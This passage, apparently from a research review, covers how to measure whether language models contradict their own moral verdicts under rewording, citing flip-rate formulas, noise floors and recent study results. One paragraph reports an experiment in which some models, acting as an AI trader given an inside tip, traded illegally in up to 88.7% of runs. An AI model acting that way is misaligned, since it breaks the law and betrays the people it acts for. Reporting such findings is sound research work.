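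The remaining errors limit what the test can show. If 6% of the pairs aren't really equivalent, they can account for at most 6 percentage points of the flip rate. A measured rate of 13.5% would still mean that the model gave contradictory verdicts on at least 7.5% of the pairs, but those errors could account for all of a measured rate of 5%.

### Asking the questions

Cho and colleagues divide each input to a language model into the text to be judged and the instructions for judging it, and allow a test to change only the text. A test for contradictory verdicts should likewise use the same instructions, the same answer options in the same order, the same version of the model, and a new conversation for each question. Even changes that seem trivial can alter verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions, without rewording them, from the user's message to the system message,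 where developers normally put standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts on unaltered dilemmas changed.

A fixed list of labels also makes the answers easy to compare. In Cho and colleagues' study, a program often failed to recognise that two differently worded answers meant the same thing, but this problem didn't arise in the inference task, which had only three possible answers.

Results from one fixed protocol could still reflect quirks of that protocol. Scherrer and colleagues addressed this by asking every MoralChoice question in six forms, combining three templates with both orders of the two actions. The templates asked the model to choose A or B, to repeat the action it preferred, or to compare the two actions. A tester can check paraphrases in a similar way by running the whole test under two protocols and comparing the flip rates.

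Each question also has to be repeated. A chat model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation between runs, but it doesn't stop the model from contradicting itself on related questions. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) found that raising the temperature made answers to the same question less consistent, while consistency across paraphrases hardly changed. A temperature of zero also hides close calls, because a model that only slightly favours "bad" will return it every time.

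Repeating the same pairs can't make up for having too few of them. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used ten paraphrase pairs, and the margin of error on each model's consistency was about 20 percentage points either way. A model that gives matching verdicts on nine of ten pairs could contradict itself rarely or on a quarter of questions.

### Flips and noise

Suppose a tester has asked both wordings of a question many times. Let pₖ be the share of runs in which the first wording gets verdict k, and qₖ the share for the second wording. If we pick one run of each at random, the chance that the verdicts differ is

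F = 1 − Σ pₖqₖ.

The flip rate is the average of F over all pairs. If you run each wording only once, it is the fraction of pairs whose verdicts differ.

The noise floor is the same calculation with two runs of the same wording, averaged over the two wordings:

B = ½(1 − Σ pₖ²) + ½(1 − Σ qₖ²).

Subtracting it leaves the flip rate above the noise floor, which simplifies to

F − B = ½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)².

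This is zero only when both wordings produce each verdict equally often, so it isolates the effect of the wording.

Take the model that answered "good" to "fasting" 19 times out of 20 and "bad" to "not eating" 11 times out of 20, with "good" the rest of the time. Here F is 54.5%, but B is 29.5%, so only 25 points are due to the wording. If it had answered "bad" to "not eating" 19 times out of 20, F would be 90.5%, B only 9.5%, and the difference 81 points. (With r runs per wording, the tester should multiply each half of B by r/(r − 1), because the formula otherwise compares some runs with themselves and makes the floor slightly too low.)

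The floor and the flip rate have to measure the same thing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original dilemma three times and used the share without three identical verdicts as their floor, which averaged 8.3% across four models. But a flip rate compares only two verdicts, and three runs have more chances to disagree than two. When two verdicts match and one differs, only two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so the corresponding floor for pairs is about 5.5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that a flip rate of 7.5% after trivial edits was largely noise, but some of it probably wasn't, since it is above the floor for pairs.

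Cho and colleagues' repeated runs also show why a single run is risky. Of the tests that failed at first, 38% failed in half or fewer of the ten runs. Cho and colleagues say that randomness was not a major concern, because the other 62% failed in most of the runs.

### Uncertainty, and whether wording causes it

Normalized entropy measures how undecided a model is about one question:

NE = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

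where K is the number of possible verdicts. It is 0 when every run gives the same verdict and 1 when all verdicts are equally common. With three labels, the model above scores 0.18 on "fasting" and 0.63 on "not eating". van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that dilemmas with higher entropy were more likely to flip when rewritten. To avoid using the same random variation twice, they calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1.

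High entropy across several wordings can mean that a model is undecided or that its answer depends on the wording, and MoralChoice has two measures for telling these apart. For example, two models might each approve of an action half the time over the six question forms. The first approves in about half of the runs of every form, so it is undecided. The second always approves in three forms and never in the other three, so its answer depends on the form of the question.

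Scherrer and colleagues first calculate the average entropy within each form. They then calculate

consistency = 1 − (1/|Z|) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄),

where Z is the set of forms, p_z the distribution of answers to form z, and p̄ the average distribution over all the forms. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. With base-2 logarithms, the undecided model has an average entropy of 1 and a consistency of 1. The model that follows the form has an average entropy of 0 and a consistency of 0. It is confident every time, but its confidence depends on how someone asks.

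These measures need labels, whereas SaGE (Semantic Graph Entropy) is designed for free-text answers. Bonagiri and colleagues took 10,000 moral questions, had a language model write five paraphrases of each, and kept those that an automatic measure scored well for preserving the meaning in different words. The model under test answered the questions, and a language model then summarised each answer as a rule of thumb, such as "you should keep your promises". The SaGE score is higher when the rules drawn from answers to the same question are more similar in meaning.

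The rules can reveal a change in principle even when the labels match, as when a model approves of a fast once for health reasons and once because religion requires it. But the score depends on how well another language model extracts the rules. On 500 questions, the score had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments of whether the answers were equivalent. That was better than simpler measures of text similarity, but too weak to be relied on in any individual case.

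### The score that credits whole groups

Another way to catch inconsistency is to give credit for a group of related questions only if the model gets all of them right:

G = (groups in which every verdict is right) / (all groups).

Gardner and colleagues use this score for contrast sets, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it in parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 moral examples. In its justice section, each group contains four human-written reasons for treating someone differently, two reasonable and two unreasonable. Random guessing gets half of the individual reasons right but only 6.3% of the groups (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The best model they tested got 59.9% of the groups right. If its errors were independent, that would correspond to about 88% accuracy on individual reasons, so a low group score doesn't always mean that a model is poor at the individual questions.

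Unlike the flip rate, G needs an answer key. It also penalises a model that is consistently wrong, which the flip rate doesn't.

### How many contradictions a given accuracy allows

The link between accuracy and contradiction is easiest to calculate for a model that chooses between two verdicts, such as "bad" and "not bad". Both members of an equivalent pair have the same right verdict, so the model contradicts itself exactly when it gets one right and the other wrong. Let a be its accuracy, and suppose that an error on one wording makes an error on the other no more or less likely. It can be right on the first and wrong on the second, with probability a(1 − a), or the other way round, with the same probability. The expected share of contradictory pairs is therefore

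2a(1 − a).

A model with 92.8% accuracy would contradict itself on about 13.4% of equivalent pairs (2 × 0.928 × 0.072) if its errors on the two questions in a pair were independent.

This isn't an estimate for Delphi, because Delphi's 92.8% score measured plausibility and Delphi has three labels. A third label raises the figure only slightly, to 13.6% if errors are split evenly between the two wrong labels, because two wrong verdicts can also contradict each other.

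Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If the model misunderstands the facts of a case, it will probably misjudge both wordings, and the pair will agree. If ρ is the correlation between errors on the two wordings, the share of contradictory pairs is 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ). At an accuracy of 92.8%, this falls to 6.7% when ρ is 0.5 and to zero when the errors always coincide. The share is highest, at 2(1 − a), when every error falls in a different pair, so at this accuracy it can be anywhere from zero to 14.4%.

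Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, use similar reasoning to judge whether a model is more consistent than its accuracy would suggest. Suppose a model gets eight of ten questions right, and the questions form five pairs. There are 45 ways to place the two errors. In 40 of them, the errors fall in different pairs, so the model gets three pairs fully right. In the other five, both errors fall in the same pair, so it gets four fully right. Getting four pairs right is therefore unusual for a model this accurate, and suggests that its errors tend to occur together. The calculation treats all questions as equally difficult, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

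### An invented test

Suppose a tester writes 50 seed cases, 25 in which the conduct is clearly bad and 25 in which it is clearly not bad. Each case gives four equivalent pairs and two contrast pairs, so there are 200 equivalent pairs and 100 contrast pairs. Every pair has its own two wordings, which makes 600 questions. The tester asks each question ten times and allows only the answers "bad" and "not bad".

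Three imaginary models take the test. The first always says "bad". The second is about 92.8% accurate, with scattered errors. The third judges cases by their general topic and often misses small changes. The table uses the first run of each question for the verdicts and all ten runs for the noise floor.

| Measure | Always "bad" | Scattered errors | Overlooks small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 400 questions in equivalent pairs | 50% | 92.8% | 93% |
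| Flip rate on equivalent pairs | 0% | 13.5% | 1% |
| Noise floor | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Flip rate above the noise floor | 0 points | 8.5 points | 0 points |
| Equivalent pairs with both verdicts right | 50% | 86% | 92.5% |
| Contrast pairs with both verdicts right | 0% | 86% | 60% |

The model that always outputs "bad" has a perfect flip rate because no paraphrase can change its verdict. But one member of every contrast pair should be judged "not bad", so the model gets none of the 100 pairs right. A test made only of paraphrases would rank it above a model that is right more than nine times out of ten.

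The third model has a less obvious version of the same problem. It is highly accurate on equivalent pairs and almost never contradicts itself on them. But it gives the same verdict to both members of 40 contrast pairs, so part of its stability comes from insensitivity to details that should change the verdict. Further training to reduce its flip rate could make this weakness worse without affecting its results on the first half of the test.

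The second model got only one verdict right in 27 of the 200 pairs, which gives its 13.5%. It got both right in 172 and neither in one. If its errors were purely random from one run to the next, its noise floor would be about 13.4%, and the wording would have no effect. The floor is 5%, so most of the flips come from the wording.

If the 200 pairs were independent, the margin of error on this flip rate would be about 5 points either way. They aren't quite independent, because four pairs share each seed case, and a model confused by one seed case may flip on all four. To allow for this, the tester can repeatedly draw 50 seed cases at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the flip rate each time. The spread of the results gives a more accurate margin.

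### Verdicts without reasons

A model could pass both halves of this test and still be a poor moral judge. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and all but one assessed verdicts. They argue that this tests too little, because a competent adviser must also notice what matters in a messy situation, recognise when information is missing, and give good reasons. Nearly all existing tests use short descriptions with the relevant facts already picked out, which the researchers compare to doing 99% of the work for the model.

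The criticism applies fully to the procedure above, because holding the facts constant means stating them. A seed case that mentions a woman's dangerously low weight can't test whether a model would have asked about it. In a real conversation, she might say only that she is fasting and feels proud of herself.

Snoswell and colleagues do include consistency across morally similar situations in their four-part account of a reasonable moral agent. The other parts are verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate justifications, and reasonable mistakes. Only 41% of the papers they surveyed measured consistency, while 75% compared verdicts with some reference answer. They doubt such answers wherever reasonable people disagree. The flip rate avoids that problem because it needs no reference answer.

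A failed test is also stronger evidence than a passed one. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but never confirm that it is right, because nobody can write every possible variation. Contradictory verdicts are a fault whatever reasons the model gives, but consistent verdicts can rest on a bad principle. A model that approved of anything described as a religious duty would give the same verdict on every wording of the woman's fast. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore reports consistency and validity separately. It counts verdicts that change with the order of presentation as inconsistency, and tests validity by whether a judgment withstands a user's slanted account of events.

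Asking models for reasons would add information, but it wouldn't replace the verdict test. Almost half of the surveyed papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but Snoswell and colleagues found none that investigated whether the justifications actually produced the verdicts. A model may have composed a fluent explanation to fit a verdict that a cue word had already determined. The paraphrase test can help detect this. If a model's stated reasons for approving of a fast are that the woman is healthy and chose it freely, its verdict should stay the same when she is described as "not eating", because both reasons still apply.

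## What tests of recent language models have found

Since 2025, researchers have tested dozens of language models for verdicts that change with the wording. The results range from almost no effect to a swing of 99 percentage points, mostly because the studies changed different things. Deleting a sentence from a long story rarely flips a verdict, but rewriting the whole story, changing the narrator or altering the answer format often does. Almost no one has measured the effect of the change in the running example, which replaces a neutral word with a loaded one in a very short phrase.

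### Small edits to long stories

The largest test of light rewording is by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who collected 2,939 posts of at least 1,000 characters from early 2025 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model deleted one sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added a short irrelevant sentence. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in 2025, and DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, judged the results. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. The four models made 129,156 judgments, including those on some heavier changes.

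The small edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts overall, not far above the rate expected from random variation between runs, but the models differed in how many of their flips chance could explain. DeepSeek V3 gave differing verdicts on 13.4% of unaltered dilemmas when asked three times, so chance could account for its whole flip rate of 8.2%. GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts on 96.1% of dilemmas, so two of its runs would disagree only about 2.6% of the time. The edits flipped 7.3% of its verdicts, so most of those flips must come from the edits. A few may be legitimate, since deleting a sentence can remove a relevant fact.

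Newer models also do well on light rewording, but the evidence is more limited. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, all released between August 2025 and April 2026. Each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models, using a different kind of question. In one prompt, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in. You can take either the dog or the device out first, and the other will stay in the water for another minute. Human raters always chose to rescue the object first, but the models often chose the dog. To check whether this depended on the phrasing, Li and colleagues had a language model reword all 285 prompts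 and kept the 262 rewordings that two other models accepted as equivalent.

After rewording, the share of answers that put the person or animal first fell by 3.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.1 for Kimi K3 and 5.6 for Jev 1.13, and rose by 2.1 for GLM 5.3 Flash. All four changes are within the margin of error. However, the overall share can stay the same even when many answers flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Jev's margin was also so wide (from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10) that the test could have missed a large shift. The result is good evidence that rewording doesn't change the models' general preference, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't change any single answer.

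### Rewriting the whole scene

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) found the 99-point swing in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They gave nine models the role of an AI agent that has to act. In one scene, the agent monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene. In another, it can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks a finance company's agent what data the company collects, and the agent can answer or just link to the privacy policy.

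Libert and colleagues wrote each scene at five levels of seriousness, for example by raising the price charged to the elderly customer, and in five completely different wordings at each level. They ran every combination 100 times. The table gives the largest gap between two wordings at the same level of seriousness.

| Model | Largest gap in how often it took the action |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 points |
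| GPT-5.4 | 97 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 73 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 55 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 46 points |

Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, and the other models are from 2025 and 2026. With 100 runs per wording, gaps this large can't be noise.

These are worst cases, each picked from 15 combinations of scene and seriousness, so they aren't directly comparable with an average flip rate of 7.5%. A model can also be consistent at most levels of seriousness but have a huge gap between wordings at one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it would take half the customer's pension. If, to use invented numbers, the model stopped recommending the plan at £12 a month in one wording and at £10 in another,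 the two wordings would get opposite answers nearly every time at £11 but agree at £5 or £20.

Libert and colleagues intended every wording to preserve the morally relevant facts, but they don't describe an independent check. Some of the gaps may therefore come from faulty paraphrases, which other researchers have found to be common.

A separate experiment measured which kinds of rewording matter most. It took a published scenario in which an AI trader receives an inside tip and changed one feature at a time. Across the four models that sometimes traded illegally, changing the names of the manager, the AI system, the stock or the tools had a weak to moderate effect (0.11 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1). Changing the company's name or the formatting had a moderate effect (0.20 to 0.25), and changing the wording and sentence structure had a strong one (above 0.53). But Llama 3.3 traded illegally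 in 0% of runs under some company names and in up to 88.7% under other variants.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, all from 2025, never traded illegally in 27,000 runs. They may have a firm rule against it, or they may have learned to recognise this well-known scenario. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study also measured how decisive the models are. On the finance question, six of the nine scored very low, and Libert and colleagues conclude that the same prompt gets opposite answers about half the time. But they averaged over the five wordings before calculating the score. A model that always answered the customer under three wordings and never under the other two would average 60% and look undecided, even though it answered each prompt the same way every time.

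They also added facts that settled the dilemma, to test whether the models would change their answers when they should. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always told the finance customer about the data. It often still did so when the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online. GPT-5.4 handled the settled versions of the same scene perfectly, but its answers to the unsettled version varied with the wording. In this scene, Claude was therefore stable under paraphrase but often insensitive to new facts, while GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern.

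### Who tells the story, and what they add

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the Reddit dilemmas from a different point of view, 24.3% of verdicts flipped, about three times as many as under small edits. The rate ranged from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5. Third-person versions flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and first-person versions without the forum's jargon flipped 21.3%. Verdicts generally shifted from blaming one party to blaming everyone or no one.

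A change of narrator can justify a change of verdict, because people who tell their own story have an interest in looking good, and a careful judge may doubt their account more than an apparently neutral observer's. But this explains little of the 21.3%, because the same person still tells the story in those versions. Part of the effect may come from the instructions, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva adapted to each format.

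Adding a single remark to the original post flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man says that caffeine gives his girlfriend severe anxiety and that he questioned her decision when she asked for a cup of Earl Grey. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the remark "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. The remark reveals something about his attitude, but not about what he did. Across all the dilemmas, defending oneself like this raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, and mentioning that other people had criticised the narrator raised it by 4.3 points.

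*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested similar pressure on nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each model answered moral questions with two options, then answered them again with an added claim that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. Strong claims for the wrong answer made the models give up a right one 37.1% of the time, and strong claims for the right answer made them correct a wrong one 36.8% of the time. On factual questions, helpful claims worked more often than misleading ones (40.2% against 31.8%). Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

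More than a third of the models' answers flipped because the prompt claimed that other people disagreed. The finding that pressure towards the answer key and pressure away from it worked about equally often is less convincing. Before any pressure, the models got only 50.3% of the moral questions right, no better than guessing, and if their first answers are unrelated to the key, the two kinds of pressure will work about equally often anyway. The question format may have caused the low score, since a model from 2020 did much better on part of the same benchmark.

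### The format and the language of the question

Verdicts also change when the story stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, about as many as moving the instructions to the system message did. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when asked the identical question again, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a larger sample of 1,200 dilemmas, the structured formats agreed with each other 67.6% of the time.

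Removing the instructions, so that the models simply replied to the post, produced the biggest change. The share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies contained no verdict. Of the verdicts, 55% differed from the structured ones, though some of the difference arose because free text is hard to classify. Two human annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time on which of the five verdicts a reply expressed, but 88.7% of the time on whether it blamed the narrator.

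Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format matters more than anything else they changed. Their comparison exaggerates the effect of format because the format tests used equal numbers of dilemmas from four verdict categories. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are by far the most stable.

Even the names of the options can change a model's answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They asked four models about the same pairs of outcomes while changing details of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

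| Change | Llama 2 7B (2023) | Mistral 7B (2023) | Llama 3 8B (2024) | Llama 3.1 70B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53.2 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 19.8 |
| The two labels swap places | 65.0 | 10.0 | 38.8 | 36.7 |
| The two outcomes swap places | 51.7 | 78.2 | 43.1 | 19.3 |
| "Respond with one word only" becomes a question | 69.0 | 8.8 | 30.2 | 11.3 |

The models' outputs were partly random, so some answers would have changed even if the questions were repeated exactly. But randomness can't explain why Mistral changed 78% of its answers in one row and 9% in another. Mistral tended to choose an option by its label or position, regardless of the outcome.

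A habit of choosing the option in a particular position can look like a moral view. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier study of the Moral Machine had put certain groups in "Case 1" much more often than others, so a model that nearly always chose "Case 1" appeared to prefer saving people of high status. When they balanced the positions, several of the apparent preferences disappeared. The larger models did have some consistent preferences, but all of these models are now old.

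Negation has an even greater effect on small models. They endorsed the actions in Elkins and Chun's dilemmas 24% of the time when the wording was "should", but up to 100% of the time under some negated wordings. Commercial models were steadier, but agreement between them fell from 73% to 59% when "should" became "should not".

Translating a question changes all of its words. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The 2026 revision covers 13 models with freely available parameters, including that year's Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. On questions written and labelled by native speakers of each language, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is a perfect match with the speakers' judgments.

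Those scores don't establish a contradiction, because Hindi and English speakers may disagree and a model could be right to answer them differently. The translated benchmarks are more relevant because the question and answer key are the same in every language, so a gap in scores means that at least some verdicts changed. English again scored best on the two benchmarks originally written in English, but on one originally written in Chinese, Russian scored best with 0.51, narrowly ahead of the other languages. Farid and colleagues checked the translations and found that they mostly kept the original meaning.

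Poorer understanding of some languages may explain much of the difference in verdicts. The models don't seem to have adopted the moral outlook of each language's speakers. Farid and colleagues analysed one model's explanations, which were based mainly on consequences in five of the six languages and on duty in Hindi.

### A loaded word in a short phrase

None of these experiments isolates the difference between "fasting" and "not eating". Deleting one sentence from a 1,000-character post leaves nearly all the facts in place, so the model can still infer what happened. In "she is fasting", the loaded word "fasting" is the only description of what she is doing. The 7.5% flip rate for small edits is therefore weak evidence about short phrases, where a single word has much more influence and more of the flips may be justified.

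Saim and Jiang (2026) ran the closest test in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*. They added one emotion word to each of 4,678 short descriptions of disputed acts from Social Chemistry, the collection that also supplied most of Delphi's training data. For example, a description of buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one began with either "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated every version from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (fully acceptable or praiseworthy).

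| Model | Average change with a positive emotion | Average change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B (2025) | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | −0.12 | −0.17 |

The average ratings from the two strongest models hardly changed. Their individual ratings still varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash, so the ratings for some descriptions shifted by a point or more.

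Saim and Jiang also used the ETHICS benchmark's groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. Adding the same emotion word to all four claims made the unreasonable pair score higher than the reasonable pair in 3% to 20% of groups, depending on the model and the emotion. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the rate was 3% or 4%. These reversals are more serious than a general shift in ratings, because a word added to every claim gives no reason to change their order.

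An emotion word adds a fact about the person, so it changes more than connotation. Remorse, for example, is an unpleasant emotion, but mentioning it made acts more acceptable, probably because people tend to forgive those who regret what they did.

Saim and Jiang report that people don't share the models' pattern. Their four annotators rated 100 situations slightly more acceptable with either kind of emotion. Four people are too few to establish that people differ from the models. The annotators also rated all three versions of each situation, so they could notice the repetition and keep their answers consistent, while the models rated each version separately. In the much larger experiments by Walker and colleagues, loaded words did change people's judgments.

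Two other studies are related to the problem but don't measure it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) adds irrelevant text before moral questions, including short ones from Delphi's Norm Bank, but doesn't reword the act being judged. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes the name "vocabulary trap" for cases in which incidental wording changes a verdict although the morally relevant content is the same. It presents the trap as a hypothesis and lists the experiments that would confirm it, starting with repeated runs on matched paraphrases that have been independently checked for equivalence.

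Psychologists have tested euphemisms on thousands of people, but it is hard to find comparable tests of current language models on cases like the running example, where one version uses a neutral word and the other a loaded near-synonym. The evidence that models would fail such tests comes from related experiments, Fitzgerald's testing of an older classifier, and anecdotes about Delphi.

### Disputed cases flip most

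Much of the variation between studies depends on how stable the model's verdict is before the wording is changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that when a model's verdict on a dilemma varied between identical runs, later changes flipped it about twice as often as when the verdict stayed the same. Verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped 8.9% of the time, while those that blamed everyone or no one flipped far more often.

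Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give two overall flip rates for verdicts that blamed no one, 30.2% and 54.0%, so it is uncertain how much more often these verdicts flipped than others. The higher figure belongs to a set of rates that can't all be right, because together they imply an average flip rate above 18%, while the reported average is 12.4%. The order of the categories is more reliable than the exact rates.

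Oh and Demberg also found that the models they tested changed many answers on real dilemmas but were accurate under every prompt when no values conflicted. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, all five models agreed on 79 of 100 scenarios. On the remaining 21, most of which philosophers also dispute, agreement was close to chance.

These findings explain why rewording can change few verdicts in one study and many in another. A collection of everyday conflicts contains many easy cases, and light rewording doesn't change the verdict on them. Libert and colleagues wrote scenes in which both options were defensible, then reworded every sentence. Rewording a question about fasting would probably change few verdicts on the man who is having a blood test, but it would be more likely to change the verdict on a pregnant woman who wants to keep a religious fast.

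### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much the models reason. If contradictions came from answering too quickly, more reasoning should reduce them. The evidence that it does is mixed, though stronger for the newest models.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 from early 2025. Their verdicts flipped 19.4% of the time when the format changed, only slightly less than the 22% to 28% for ordinary models. The reasoning models often rechecked their conclusions, but their verdicts were least stable on the dilemmas where they did. When rechecking appeared under all three formats, the verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never appeared. Rechecking probably didn't cause the instability, since hard dilemmas give a model more to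 check and also make its verdict more likely to flip.

A better comparison uses the same model with reasoning on and off. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, turning reasoning on changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Reasoning didn't make verdicts more consistent across paraphrases. Claude and DeepSeek each fell from ten matching pairs to nine, but a difference of one pair is too small to show harm. The amount of reasoning also differed greatly between models, with Claude writing an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) per question and Qwen writing 2,639.

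On the 21 disputed scenarios, reasoning raised the number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. This is weaker evidence for the benefit of reasoning than it seems, because the study chose scenarios on which the models disagreed with reasoning off. Some of that disagreement was chance, so agreement would tend to rise on a second measurement anyway. Results were more encouraging on ten sets of scenarios in which only details such as a person's race or age differed within each set. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's verdicts varied within one set instead of three, and GPT-5.5's within one instead of two.

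Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on 2026 models. They asked the models each of the 285 questions about a person or animal and an object four times, at different levels of reasoning. The table gives the share of questions on which each model never switched between the two options.

| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.4% | 85.3% |
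| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9% | 89.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.9% | 84.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62.5% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.2% | 54.0% |
| dots3-note-prev | 29.8% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 24.9% | 83.9% |

Reasoning made six of the eight models much more consistent, and the other two were already consistent. With reasoning, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that put the person or animal first fell from 31% to 2.5%, but its answers became no more consistent. This test repeated identical questions, so the gains in consistency show less noise, not necessarily less sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues tested paraphrases only at the lowest level of reasoning.

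The content of the reasoning matters more than its length. On eight scenes that Li and colleagues had chosen because models often put the low-risk person or animal first, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning always stated correctly that the object was at greater risk. It still put the person or animal first 57.8% of the time, up from 22.6% without reasoning (counting only conversations in which it had judged the risks correctly). Someone could defend that choice as a duty of care, so it isn't necessarily a contradiction. But the choice also became more common when the researchers interrupted the reasoning of four models and inserted a sentence to the effect that living beings take priority over property. This raised its share by 19 to 38 percentage points, while a reminder of the physical risks lowered it by at most about 5.

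More reasoning could make a model more confident in two conflicting verdicts without making them agree. This could happen if "fasting" leads the model to begin its reasoning with respect for religious practice, while "not eating" leads it to begin with the dangers of hunger. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, had a similar limitation in Kim and Flanigan's experiment, where it made the older models more likely to follow misleading pressure as well as helpful pressure.

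## Reconciling conflicting verdicts when the model answers

A developer who can't retrain a model can still deal with conflicting verdicts, such as "good" for "fasting" and "bad" for "not eating", before the user receives an answer. A program between the user and the model can ask the model several versions of the question and combine the verdicts. It can also ask the user for the fact that would settle the matter.

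### Asking several ways and taking a vote

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. This is called self-consistency, although it compares only answers to the same question. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the most common answer becomes almost certain to be right as the number of runs increases, if the runs are independent and each is more than 50% likely to be right.

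Voting strengthens whichever verdict the model already favours. A model that is right 70% of the time will be right in about 84% of majority votes over five runs, but one that is right only 40% of the time will be right in about 32%. Voting makes the verdicts more stable in both cases, but in the second it also makes them wrong more often.

A vote over paraphrases could also cancel some of the effect of wording. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, give a formula for robot movements that applies equally well to moral scores. Suppose the model's score for wording k is s* + bₖ + eₖ, where s* is the right score, bₖ is the error this wording always adds, and eₖ is random error that averages zero. If the random errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the expected squared error of the average over K wordings is

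(average of the bₖ)² + σ²/K.

Four wordings cut the random part to a quarter. The other part shrinks only if the wordings push in different directions.

Suppose a dangerous fast deserves a score of −0.5, where anything above zero means "good". If the phrasings "fasting", "keeping a fast" and "observing a fast" raise the score by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, the average score is +0.1, and repeating the same three phrasings will not change it. Adding "starving herself", which lowers the score by 0.2, brings the average down to −0.1, so the choice of paraphrases changes the verdict from good to bad.

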